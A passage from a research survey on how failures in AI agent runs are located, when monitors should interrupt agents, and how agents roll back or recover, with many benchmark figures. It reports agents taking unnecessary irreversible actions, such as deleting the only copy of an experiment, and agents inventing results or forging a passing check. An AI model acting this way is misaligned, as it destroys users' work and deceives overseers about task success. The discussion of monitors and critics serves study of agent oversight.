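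After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3 percent of the time in software repair and 5 percent in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the rates were 40 and 58 percent. This is consistent with mistakes leading to more mistakes, but difficult runs also have more errors throughout, which would produce some of this pattern.

The end of a failed run was a poor place to look for the cause. In 84 percent of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own. About 43 percent of all failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up gradually.

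Rahman and colleagues used these data to build TRAVERSE, a benchmark for models that search records for errors. They tested six large models as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the best result in each column, which did not always come from the same judge. The two columns on the right give F1 scores for the easier task of deciding whether a run contains an error at all. The last column shows the score a program would get by calling every run a failure.

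| Runs | Average length | Exact step found | Within three steps | Error detected (F1) | Always answering "failed" (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28 steps | 26.8% | 48.7% | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| Terminal | 33 steps | 32.3% | 54.2% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| Science | 10 steps | 63.2% | 84.2% | 80.0% | 54.3% |

On the longer runs, the best judge was only slightly better than a program that labels every run a failure. The judges also made different kinds of errors. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32 percent of the failures.

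Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, to label every step as correct or incorrect. Because most steps are correct, a model that approves every step can look accurate. To prevent this, they multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout recognised by the share of incorrect steps that it recognised, and based the reward for a failed run on the product. If Scout approves every step, the second share is zero, so the product is also zero.

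Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the large judges, including in the science runs, which it wasn't trained on. On a set of terminal tasks, picking the attempt that Scout rated highest out of several gave a success rate of 90.2 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. This method requires several complete attempts, so it can't help a robot that has only one plate.

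A search for the first mistake can also miss the most harmful step. Rahman and colleagues examined all the runs, including those scored as solved, and found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75 percent were irreversible. In one run scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Other agents invented results or forged a passing check, which is more deliberate than the false claims of completion in robot runs.

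### Restarting the agent from the middle of a run

A label for the first mistake records someone's judgement of a transcript. It doesn't show what the agent would have done next if it had continued from that point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this directly for software agents. For each step t of a failed run, they estimated

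V(t) = the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t with the steps it has left

If V(t) is the agent's chance of success after step t, the loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). In a failed run, the losses add up to the agent's chance of success at the start, because V ends at zero. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss the "decisive step".

They estimated V as follows:

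1. They repeated the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the computer environment and checked that every result matched the original.
2. At regular points, they let the agent continue eight times from the same state and counted the successes.
3. Where the success rate fell sharply between two points, they tested the steps in between to narrow down the drop.
4. They looked for the point of no return, the earliest step from which they could be 95 percent confident that the chance of success was below 15 percent and stayed there.

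In practice, meeting the last condition takes about 24 restarts without a success, and even then the true success rate could be as high as about 10 percent.

The following invented run by the table-laying robot shows how the first mistake, the decisive step and the point of no return can differ:

| Step | Event | Chance before | Chance after | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Picks up the wrong knife and puts it back | 60% | 60% | 0% |
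| 20 | Puts the glass where its forearm will later pass | 60% | 24% | 60% |
| 35 | Starts to lower the plate without checking the glass | 24% | 12% | 20% |
| 36 | Hits the glass and breaks the only plate | 12% | 0% | 20% |

The robot makes its first mistake at step 10, but it corrects the mistake, so this does not affect the outcome. The decisive step is step 20, when the robot places the glass, though the placement may look normal. The robot could still have moved the glass up to step 35, so the point of no return is step 36. Step 36 is also the only physically irreversible event in the run, but it accounts for only a fifth of the loss because the robot was already likely to fail by then.

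Shen and colleagues measured V for 47 failed runs by an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B. They then had four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, mark the first mistake in each run using the instructions from TRAVERSE. The models chose the decisive step in only 7 of their 188 answers. They chose an earlier step in 67, a later step up to the point of no return in 45, and a step after that point in 43. In the other 26, they answered that the run contained no mistake.

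At 66 percent of the labelled steps, the agent's estimated chance of success did not drop. This is expected for labels after the point of no return, where the chance was already close to zero. Small drops would also be hard to detect, because the estimates typically came from 16 restarts on each side of the labelled step. At a success rate around 30 percent, that gives the difference a standard error of about 16 points. But large measured drops, of 20 points or more, occurred at only four of the 95 different steps tested this way.

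Newer judges were not clearly better. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had mixed in. A human annotator marked one in 1 of 10, but 5 of the 10 steps tested from the annotator's labels also showed no drop.

The decisive step usually came early, at a median of 28 percent of the way through the run, and the point of no return followed a median of 6 steps later. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit to the software. In most decisive steps the agent only read information, so it typically went wrong by settling on a wrong explanation before it had changed anything. The judges disproportionately labeled edits as decisive, where the wrong explanation became visible in the code.

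In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so it makes little sense to look for one decisive step in those runs. The method is also unreliable at identifying a decisive step. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeated measurements of their curves, they recovered the exact step only 28 percent of the time. They consider the point of no return more reliable.

The curves were also more useful than the labels for deciding when to abandon a run. In calculations based on the measured curves, restarting once a new attempt was clearly more likely to succeed raised the expected success rate from 44 to 57 percent. Restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

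Analysing each failed run took an average of 331 continuations. If each continuation lasted three minutes on a robot, analysing one failure would take more than 16 hours, and someone would have to restore the kitchen exactly before every attempt. Even in software, about a quarter of the recorded runs could not be reproduced.

### Mistakes the agent would make again

A step can cause a failure even if V drops little or not at all, because V depends on what the agent usually does from that point. Suppose a robot puts the glass in the path of its forearm in 95 percent of its attempts and always fails when it does, but succeeds in 60 percent of the other attempts. Just before it places the glass, its chance of success is only 3 percent, so the mistake can lower V by at most 3 points, although it causes almost every failure. Shen and colleagues studied only tasks that the agent solved in two to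 six of eight attempts, which leaves out mistakes as regular as this one.

To find such mistakes, an investigator has to try a different action. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with 62 failures by agents in a simulated back office, where the work included refunds and stock corrections. The agents failed these tasks so regularly that repeating their original action led to success only 3.5 percent of the time. Another model read the failed run, chose one step and proposed a replacement action. The original agent then continued from there five times. The score was

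repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The best of 13 models achieved an average repair of 51.3 points. So in many of these runs, changing one action would have made success likely, even though a curve of V would have been almost flat and close to zero. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, although a repair that needs two changed actions would not count.

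Restarts also can't show whether the goal had become unreachable for every agent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests this in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. After each step, a program checks whether the remaining correct actions would still produce the required final records. Those actions stopped being sufficient in only 66 of 596 failed runs. In the other 530, they could still have completed the task when the run ended, so by this test the agent had done nothing irreversible. The goal became unreachable in 36 percent of the airline failures and 2 percent of the shop failures, which suggests that the rules of the setting matter a great deal.

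The same paper shows that a judge can score well on a benchmark without analyzing what happened in the run. Rules that guessed the faulty step from its position alone matched the conventional labels in up to 96 percent of cases, but the same rules did no better than chance on the 66 failures with a verified change.

### Restarts in a simulated household

The closest evidence for household work comes from ALFWorld, a text simulator of chores. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) asked whether restarts give a stable measure of which steps mattered. The experiment used an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Zhang selected four steps in each of 43 runs. At each step, Zhang restarted the agent 16 times with its original action and 16 times with each of four alternatives. A step's effect was the success rate with the original action minus the average rate with the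 alternatives. Zhang then repeated the experiment with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

The two sets of measurements agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (correlation 0.74) but much less on how the steps ranked (rank correlation 0.33). This is probably because a few steps had large effects while most had effects close to zero, where the order is due to chance. Only 3 of the 172 steps had an effect distinguishable from zero.

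Zhang also tested whether finding a suspicious step helps to rescue a failed run. In 30 failed runs, Zhang used a score based on the agent's confidence to choose one of the four steps, and used earlier restarts to identify the alternative action that worked best there. Using that alternative clearly helped, raising the success rate by 8.5 points compared with repeating the original action. But choosing the step by its score was only 3.3 points better than choosing one at random, with an uncertainty range of −2.1 to 13.3 points, so the benefit of using the score to choose the step remained unproven.

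This evidence against locating errors is weakened by the limit of four candidate steps per run, which often excluded the decisive step. However, when Zhang allowed any eligible step, choosing the alternative by its earlier success no longer clearly helped either, with a gain of 0.8 points.

### Evidence that was already in the record

An investigator who cannot restart the agent can still search the record for information that contradicts what the agent believed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents that answered questions or wrote programs. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the evidence. One noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still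 reported the gyms as verified. Something similar happened in a physical task in HospitalBench, where some agents took the wrong forceps after seeing the card that shows which pair to keep.

The median error began 18 percent of the way through the run. Human annotators had marked a decisive step in 88 of the runs. Wang and colleagues traced the error to an earlier step in 37 of these, the same step in 40 and a later one in 11. When the origin was earlier, a wrong assumption had usually entered the plan or the list of facts before anyone acted on it.

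An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated the error.

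Claude, a language model, made these annotations, and no person has checked a sample of them. One finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgement because it comes from a text search of the larger collection that supplied most of the runs. In that collection, 26 of 58 runs by one system ended when a content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators attributed 21 of those failures to one of the other agents, most often the one that browsed the web.

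## When an alarm should stop the agent

Acting on an alarm can make matters worse even when the monitor is usually right. If a robot halts with a plate in mid-air, it may spoil a run that was going well. If the plate has already broken, halting saves only time. Whether to interrupt therefore depends on how likely the run is to fail and how interrupting affects both good and bad runs.

### The break-even rule

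Suppose a run will fail with probability p if nobody interferes. An interruption rescues a failing run with probability r and spoils a run that would have succeeded with probability d. On average, interrupting gains p × r successes and loses (1 − p) × d, so it helps only if

p × r > (1 − p) × d

which rearranges to

p > d / (r + d)

If r is 0.3 and the interruption spoils one good run in ten, the threshold is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25 percent. If it spoils six in ten, the threshold rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67 percent.

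For a single alarm, p is the chance that the run fails after the alarm goes off, and it depends on how common failures are. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of failures and raises false alarms in 10 percent of good runs. If half of all runs fail, 89 percent of its alarms are correct. If one run in ten fails, only 47 percent are correct, which is high enough to justify the gentler interruption but not the rougher one.

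So far the rule counts only completed tasks. Let h be the irreversible damage that interrupting a failing run prevents on average, measured in completed tasks. The threshold becomes

d / (r + h + d)

If interrupting prevents half of all accidents, and each accident is as bad as two failed tasks, h is 1. The thresholds then fall from 25 to 7 percent and from 67 to 32 percent. This applies only if the alarm comes before the damage. Once the last plate has broken, r and h are both zero, and interrupting can't help the task at any level of risk.

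Interruptions can also cause losses of their own, such as a person's time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) says the expected gain has to exceed that loss. If every interruption loses the equivalent of a tenth of a task, the threshold rises from 25 percent to 50 percent.

### An accurate critic that did not help

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used the basic rule in *The Intervention Paradox* to explain why a good failure predictor often made agents worse. The predictor, or critic, was a small language model with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the same measure as the ROC-AUC used for robot monitors, and guessing scores 0.5 on it. When the critic estimated the risk of failure at more than 60 percent, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The software could intervene up to three times per run.

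The table shows success rates without the critic and with the best of four critic settings. HotPotQA has questions that require several facts, GAIA has research tasks for a digital assistant, and ALFWorld has household chores in text.

| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 tasks | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA, 30 tasks | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
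| ALFWorld, 202 tasks | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

One set of 100 HotPotQA runs shows how the losses arose. Without the critic, Qwen-3-8B solved 58. The interventions turned 7 of the 42 failures into successes and 11 of the 58 successes into failures, so r was 17 percent and d was 19 percent. The threshold was therefore 53 percent, but only 42 percent of the runs failed without the critic.

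The critic intervened at least three times in 78 of the 100 tasks, and at least 36 of those 78 must be tasks the agent could solve without help. A critic can have a high AUROC, meaning that it ranks runs well, and still score many good runs above the chosen threshold. The agent succeeded in 51 percent of tasks when the critic chose when to interrupt, and in 49 percent when interruptions came at random steps at the same rate.

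All the losses that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run it had correctly identified the Cantonese slang term as "Gweilo", but after three interventions it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling. Even with perfect prediction, intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points, because the agents seldom made good use of the second chance.

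The paper also gives combined rates for HotPotQA and GAIA:

| Agent | Failing runs rescued | Good runs spoiled | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 25% | 15% | 37% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17% | 22% | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12% | 35% | 75% |

These rates come from counts in which 72 to 74 percent of runs failed. At that failure rate, the critic should have helped GLM and Qwen, but neither improved on either set of tasks. The counts may cover different runs than the paper describes, so the order of the three agents is more believable than the exact rates.

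Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring r and d on about 50 tasks before using a critic. In their ALFWorld pilot, r was 12 percent and d was 56 percent. Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time, which was above the threshold of 82 percent, so the rule predicted a small benefit, and the full test showed one. But the pilot's rates correspond to about 16 rescued runs and 9 spoiled ones, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable 11 percent of the time. A pilot of this size can therefore hardly confirm a small gain, though it can reveal severe harm.

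### Repairs after a definite error

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a much better result for software agents. Over 120 runs, detecting errors and rolling the agent back raised the success rate from 52 to 73 percent. The paper also presents a statistical monitor that scores each step in about 0.2 milliseconds, but it did not trigger the successful repairs.

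Two simple programmed checks together caught 96 percent of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 good runs. One recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the results its tools had returned, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 11 of the 63 good runs, or 17 percent.

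When a check failed, the software returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and told it which check had failed, but not the correct value. The agent then recovered 25 of 55 failed runs (45 percent). When it retried from the same step without being told which check had failed, it recovered 16 percent. The checks never interrupted a correct run, so d and the threshold were both zero.

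That explains much of the contrast with the critic, which predicted failure from the first steps of a run, while the check on the total ran only once there was an answer to test. Dubey's statistical monitor might have done no better than the critic. If it had triggered plain retries, r would have been about 9 percent, since the monitor detected 54 percent of failures and a retry repaired 16 percent. If every false alarm had also spoiled a good run, the threshold would have been 67 percent, above the 48 percent of runs that failed.

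The tasks also suited this method because a program could recompute the answers, and returning to an earlier step only required restoring the conversation. A robot in a kitchen would have to restore the kitchen too. It can check whether its gripper is empty, but it can't determine by calculation whether a salad is safe to eat.

### What a false alarm costs a robot

When a robot stops unnecessarily, someone may have to put every object back. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this work in simulations with vision-language-action models. In its main calculation, an alarm stops the robot, someone resets the scene, and the robot starts again. Each reset adds a penalty of 1, and the time for a typical successful run adds 0.1.

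One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, failed in 14 percent of runs. Even an ideal monitor that recognised every failing run at the start would save time overall only if it raised false alarms in no more than about 3 percent of the successful runs. Stopping a failing run saves at most 0.23 units of time, while a false alarm adds a full reset and another attempt.

A real monitor, which measured how long the gripper had been nearly still, caught 88 percent of these failures, on average at step 133 of 220. To be worth using, it needed a false-alarm rate of no more than 1 percent, but its actual rate was 7 percent, so using it raised the cost of each completed task from 0.30 to 0.38 units. In their two main tests, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found no monitor that was clearly better than never intervening. In a harder setting, where 34 percent of runs failed, one monitor reduced the cost slightly.

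All the failures in these tests were runs that reached the time limit, and the calculation does not account for damage. Suppose instead that every failed run also broke something, and that each alarm came in time to prevent it. With this damage added to the published figures, the same monitor would break even once the damage was equivalent to about 0.6 resets. A monitor that would only waste time on a robot moving wooden blocks could therefore be worth using on one handling irreplaceable samples.

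An alarm's usefulness also depends on how the robot responds. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a point from which carrying on would have given the robot roughly an even chance of success, the researchers' standard for a recoverable state. When the robot could also pause, release what it held and pull back before continuing, the number rose to 34. With this manoeuvre in place of the reset, the monitors' alarms did 3 to 13 times less harm, though they were still not clearly worthwhile.

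*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an even gentler interruption. Its simulated household robot keeps moving while the model rewrites the rest of the current group of movements. Calibration limits how often the first rewrite in a good run is unnecessary. The robot completed 36.1 percent of tasks, compared with 27.6 percent when it replanned about as often but at fixed intervals. Switching from fixed intervals to alarms accounted for 3.9 points of the 8.5-point gain, and better rewriting and memory accounted for the rest.

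### When the same risk calls for different actions

The break-even rule uses average values of r and d, but two runs with the same chance of failure may differ in whether anyone can still save them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Calibration Is Not Control* by replaying ALFWorld runs to the same point and trying three options: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70 percent, handing over was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting in 48 percent.

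No threshold on the risk score can separate these cases. The researchers therefore trained the monitor to predict how well a handover would turn out instead of whether the agent would fail. With the same inputs and method, this change removed about 80 percent of the loss from choosing the wrong option. In a test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller trained on the outcomes of the options handed over in 35 percent of runs and completed 45 percent of tasks. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over more often, in 48 percent of runs, but completed fewer tasks, 37 percent.

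### Giving up early

Quitting for good never rescues a task and always spoils a run that would have succeeded, so r is 0 and d is 1. The threshold is therefore 1 / (1 + h), where h includes saved time as well as prevented damage. If quitting a doomed run saves the equivalent of a quarter of a task, the agent should quit only when failure is at least 80 percent likely. If quitting saves an instrument worth nine tasks, a 10 percent chance of failure is enough.

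Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, tested early exit in five text environments, three with simulated physical tasks and two with games. In one version, the prompt told the agent it could stop. In the other, the same language model was asked after every step whether the run should end. The table shows results for the second version with Llama 3.1 70B. Progress is the highest share of subgoals met at any one point in the run.

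| Environment | Average steps | Progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household chores | 19.0 → 13.4 | 81.1% → 79.3% | 76.1% → 70.2% |
| ScienceWorld, experiments | 31.4 → 17.4 | 67.5% → 63.6% | 34.4% → 27.8% |
| BabyAI, moving around a grid | 26.4 → 13.3 | 62.8% → 59.3% | 49.1% → 42.0% |
| PDDL, planning games | 31.1 → 23.0 | 62.2% → 63.5% | 45.0% → 43.3% |
| Jericho, text adventures | 32.3 → 21.7 | 55.9% → 38.5% | 35.0% → 20.0% |

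Early exit cut the number of steps by 26 to 50 percent. Lu and colleagues call the drop in performance minor. That is fair for progress in four of the environments, but the share of tasks completed fell by 6 to 7 percentage points in all three physical simulations because some agents stopped just short of the goal. In BabyAI, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, estimated its chances of success poorly. It quit after 6.6 steps on average, and its success rate fell from 41 to 16 percent.

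The saved steps are more useful if another agent can take over. In ALFWorld, having a weaker model quit early and leave the remaining steps to Llama 3.1 70B raised the score by more than 10 points within the same 40-step limit. This works only if the second agent can still succeed from the state the first one leaves.

### Asking a person for help

A person can sometimes undo an error that a robot can't, for example by picking up a mug that has rolled out of the robot's reach. In Leave No Trace, a 2017 training method, the robot asked for help whenever it had tried and failed to return to its starting conditions. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) instead trained the agent to recognise irreversible states. The agent asks a person to reset the scene when it estimates that its current state is more likely irreversible than not.

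To learn which states are irreversible, the agent needs labeled examples of both reversible and irreversible states, but a person can't label millions of them. Xie and colleagues noticed that a person can label a whole run by marking where it becomes irreversible. Every state after that point is irreversible until someone intervenes, and every state before it is reversible because the agent could still continue to the last reversible state and get back from there.

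Suppose a robot knocks a mug off the table at step 700 of 1,000. The person first labels step 500 as reversible, which means all the earlier steps are reversible too. They then label step 750 as irreversible, so the first irreversible state must lie between steps 500 and 750 and every step after 750 is also irreversible. They keep labelling the midpoint of the remaining range, and after about ten labels they have found the first irreversible state and can label all 1,000 steps.

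In a simulated maze, this took about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. During training, the agents asked for 80 resets in a task where they moved a mug and 124 in one where they inserted a peg, roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Training also penalised the agents for entering irreversible states, so they needed help less often as they learned.

The labelling depends on a strict definition of irreversible. A person who labels states by whether recovery looks likely can get them wrong, because the odds can improve again during a run. In 8 of the 20 failed runs that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined closely, the chance of success with the scripted manoeuvre did not simply fall over time. The agent asks for help only after it believes it has entered an irreversible state, which is acceptable in training if a person can put the mug back, but too late if the agent has broken the only plate.

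Later systems often use simpler triggers. The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) consults a human expert after more than three consecutive subtasks time out. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a robot calls a remote operator when a physical action fails, and its language model then replans from the state the operator leaves. Both rules apply only after a visible failure, so neither would stop a robot before its first irreversible mistake.

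Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, criticise earlier methods, including the one by Xie and colleagues, for not considering whether the person's help is likely to work. They trained a robot to ask when it was making little progress and similar requests had led to useful help before. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor area and also checked the objects it had detected.

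With trained alerts instead of alerts based on fixed limits, the number of alerts fell from 17.0 to 10.7 per ten-minute session, and the area explored rose from 596 to 678 square metres. Participants reported a lower workload. Most of the robot's difficulties were blocked paths and repeated routes, where a late request causes a delay but the robot can usually still continue. The study therefore supports asking less often, but it did not test whether the robot would ask before doing something irreversible.

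## Returning to an earlier state or repairing the damage

An agent that notices an error still has to reach a state from which it can finish the task. In a simulator, software can restore a saved copy of the world. A robot can try to reverse its actions physically, for example by lifting the plate again and moving its arm back. It can also use forward recovery, which means continuing towards the goal from the state the error left. The table compares these options for the table-laying robot.

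| | Restoring a saved state | Reversing actions physically | Forward recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A displaced fork | Returns to exactly where it was | Returns to within a few millimetres | The robot straightens it |
| A broken plate | Is whole again | Stays broken | Stays broken, so the robot needs a spare |
| Time and battery charge | Return to their earlier values if the saved copy includes them | The reversal uses more of both | The repair uses more of both |
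| What it requires | A simulator that can reload or exactly repeat the past | An inverse for every action since the error | A route from the damaged state to the goal |

A real robot can use only physical reversal and forward recovery. HELM's rollback, a physical reversal, worked better than forward recovery in simulation. But in a real kitchen, every reversing movement passes the finished work again and may disturb it.

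Some simulators, such as ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, have no general function for reloading a saved state, so researchers restart the task and repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen step. This works because the same actions always have the same results in these simulators. A robot's actions are less repeatable. If each action had a 99 percent chance of the same result, a sequence of 50 would repeat exactly only about 61 percent of the time.

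### Who decides to rewind, and what the agent remembers

Two methods from autumn 2026 restore earlier states in ScienceWorld while letting the agent keep what it has learned. They differ mainly in who decides to go back.

In Rollback-Induced Reflection, the method that Yu and colleagues developed, the acting agent can only request a rewind and give a reason. A reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also checks the run without a request, and after each check it rates the urgency of the next one from 0 to 1. With urgency u, the next check comes after

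4 + 4 × (1 − u) steps

so a worrying run gets a check after four steps and a smooth one after eight. If the reviewer approves a rewind, the model first picks out the stretch of the run that probably contains the error. Within that stretch, it chooses the latest saved state in which the obstacle is absent, to preserve as much progress as possible.

The agent's memory of the abandoned steps includes the goal, facts about the environment, milestones it reached, and an explanation of why the last attempt failed. It leaves out where the agent is and what it is holding, because the rewind changes both. A table-laying robot could remember that the left cupboard contains a spare plate, but not that it has a fork in its gripper.

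Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*, instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make the decision itself. In place of an ordinary action, the model can name an earlier step to return to. Before the software restores that step, the model writes a short note about the attempt it is abandoning, and the note stays in its context. During training, the model earns a reward for each note:

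reward = progress after the rewind − progress in the abandoned attempt

Both terms cover what the agent did from the restored state onwards. If the abandoned attempt reached 40 points in ScienceWorld and the new one reaches 70, the reward is 30. The reward depends on the next attempt as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from the note.

### How much came from resetting the world

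Yu and colleagues tested the memory and the rewinding separately on 271 ScienceWorld tasks. The table gives success rates. The "neither" column shows results for ReAct, which has no reviewer.

| Model | Neither | Memory only | Rewinding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 79.7% |

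The "memory only" column is the most relevant to a real robot because that version corrects the agent without resetting anything. It achieved 29 to 58 percent of the full gain, depending on the model. The rest depended on resetting, which a robot in a kitchen can't do.

Rewinding to the wrong place was worse than not rewinding. With Qwen3.8-27B, the success rate was 71.6 percent when always returning to the start of the task and 72.0 percent when choosing the state in a single step, compared with 75.6 percent for memory alone. The full method rewound only about once per task.

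Ye and colleagues also found that the option to rewind was not enough. On ScienceWorld, it slightly lowered the success rates of most of the other methods they tested, while their own trained model improved:

| Environment | No rewinding | Rewinding within one attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 56.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |
| ALFWorld | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| Sokoban | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
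| Minesweeper | 58.8% | 63.5% | 95.3% |

The run ends at the first irreversible failure in the middle column, while in the last column the software restores an earlier state even after such a failure. On ScienceWorld, 9.2 of the 14.5 points gained came from this change, which gives the agent both further attempts and its notes from the failed ones.

Minesweeper shows why these extra attempts overstate what a robot could do. The player uncovers squares on a grid and loses by uncovering a mine. After the reset, an agent that has uncovered a mine can avoid that square. A robot might similarly learn that a plate is too slippery for a certain grasp, but only by dropping the plate, which it cannot undo.

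The way the trials counted effort also makes rewinding look easier than it would be on a robot. Every trial had a limit of 60 calls to the language model, and a rewind did not refund any, but the actions that the software repeated to restore a state did not count. A robot would use time and battery charge on each of them. Ye and colleagues warn against interpreting state restoration in these environments as a way to reverse the consequences of real actions, and Yu and colleagues note that restoring a saved state can't retract an email.

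### The battery in the workshop

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a rewind succeeds for a reason that nobody identified. The ScienceWorld agent must choose a non-living thing and put it in an orange box in the bedroom.

1. In the workshop, the agent focuses on a battery but doesn't pick it up.
2. It goes to the bedroom and tries to move the battery into the box. The simulator returns the message "No known action matches that input."
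3. The agent blames the wording of its command and requests a rewind, which the reviewer refuses. It then tries "pick up battery", and the same message appears, because the battery is still in the workshop.
4. The agent puts a finger painting in the box instead. It then doubts whether a painting qualifies and requests another rewind, which the reviewer approves.
5. The software returns the agent to the workshop, just before it focused on the battery. The agent focuses on it again and repeats "pick up battery". This time the command works, and the agent carries the battery to the bedroom and completes the task.

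The command was the same both times, and only the agent's location had changed. The reviewer approved the rewind because of the painting, and the memory kept after the rewind still attributed the mistake to the wording of the command. The rewind therefore corrected a mistake that neither the agent nor the reviewer had diagnosed.

Forward recovery would probably have worked too. The agent could have returned to the workshop with one command and picked up the battery. In another published success, the agent had put a spray bottle on the toilet instead of a soap bottle, but the instruction didn't require it to remove the spray bottle before fetching the soap bottle. In the third, which involved reading a spreadsheet, Yu and colleagues say an agent that changed its strategy without rewinding could plausibly have succeeded. In these examples, rewinding served more to get the agent out of confusion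 than to undo damage.

Rewinding can also preserve the cause of a failure. An ALFWorld agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it began by picking up a hand towel, which left it no free hand. Every later attempt to pick up the cloth returned "Nothing happens." The first rewinds returned the agent to a state in which it was still holding the towel, because the software counted picking up the towel as progress.

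The fourth rewind finally returned the agent to the start with its hand empty, but by then its memory contained a false entry that the cloth couldn't be picked up, and the agent took the towel again. It ran out of steps after nine rewinds. Putting the towel down would have freed its hand without a rewind.

### Revising the plan instead of the world

*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the plan and leaves the environment as it is. It gives the agent a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal at the top. The language model checks whether the top goal still serves the task and whether the agent can pursue it now. It does this when a goal reaches the top, after a failed action, and after an important change in the environment.

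If something is missing, the software adds it to the stack as a new goal. In the battery example, the check could show that the agent can't fill the box because the battery is in another room. The software would then put "Fetch the battery from the workshop" on top of the stack, and the agent would return to the box afterwards.

After two consecutive failures on the same goal, the model chooses one of four explanations, each with a fixed response:

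| Explanation | Response |
|---|---|
| A requirement is missing | Add it as a new goal |
| The task was divided up badly | Drop the current goal and plan again from the one below it |
| The failure is temporary | Try again, up to a limit |
| The current path can't succeed | Mark it as failed and plan again from the goal below it |

Dropping a goal doesn't undo any actions. The agent makes its new plan from the current observation, including any changes the abandoned plan made. A robot could use this method in a real kitchen, but it would have to recognise failed actions from its sensors.

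On ScienceWorld, the method raised success from 33.2 to 47.4 percent with Qwen3.5-9B, from 50.7 to 57.4 percent with GPT-4o, and from 57.8 to 71.6 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. These gains of 7 to 14 points are at least comparable to the 5 to 10 points that Yu and colleagues obtained with rewinding, which suggests that agents can recover from many ScienceWorld failures without a reset. The two studies used different models, tasks and step limits, so they don't show which method is better.

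The method needs both the check and the diagnosis. With GPT-4o, removing the diagnosis lowered success on ScienceWorld to 48.3 percent, below the 50.7 percent for plain ReAct. With Qwen3.5-9B, the extra checks made the average ScienceWorld run use about 2.4 times as many tokens. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken judgement can corrupt the stack and that the method can't undo irreversible effects.

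### Four stages of recovery in TEACh

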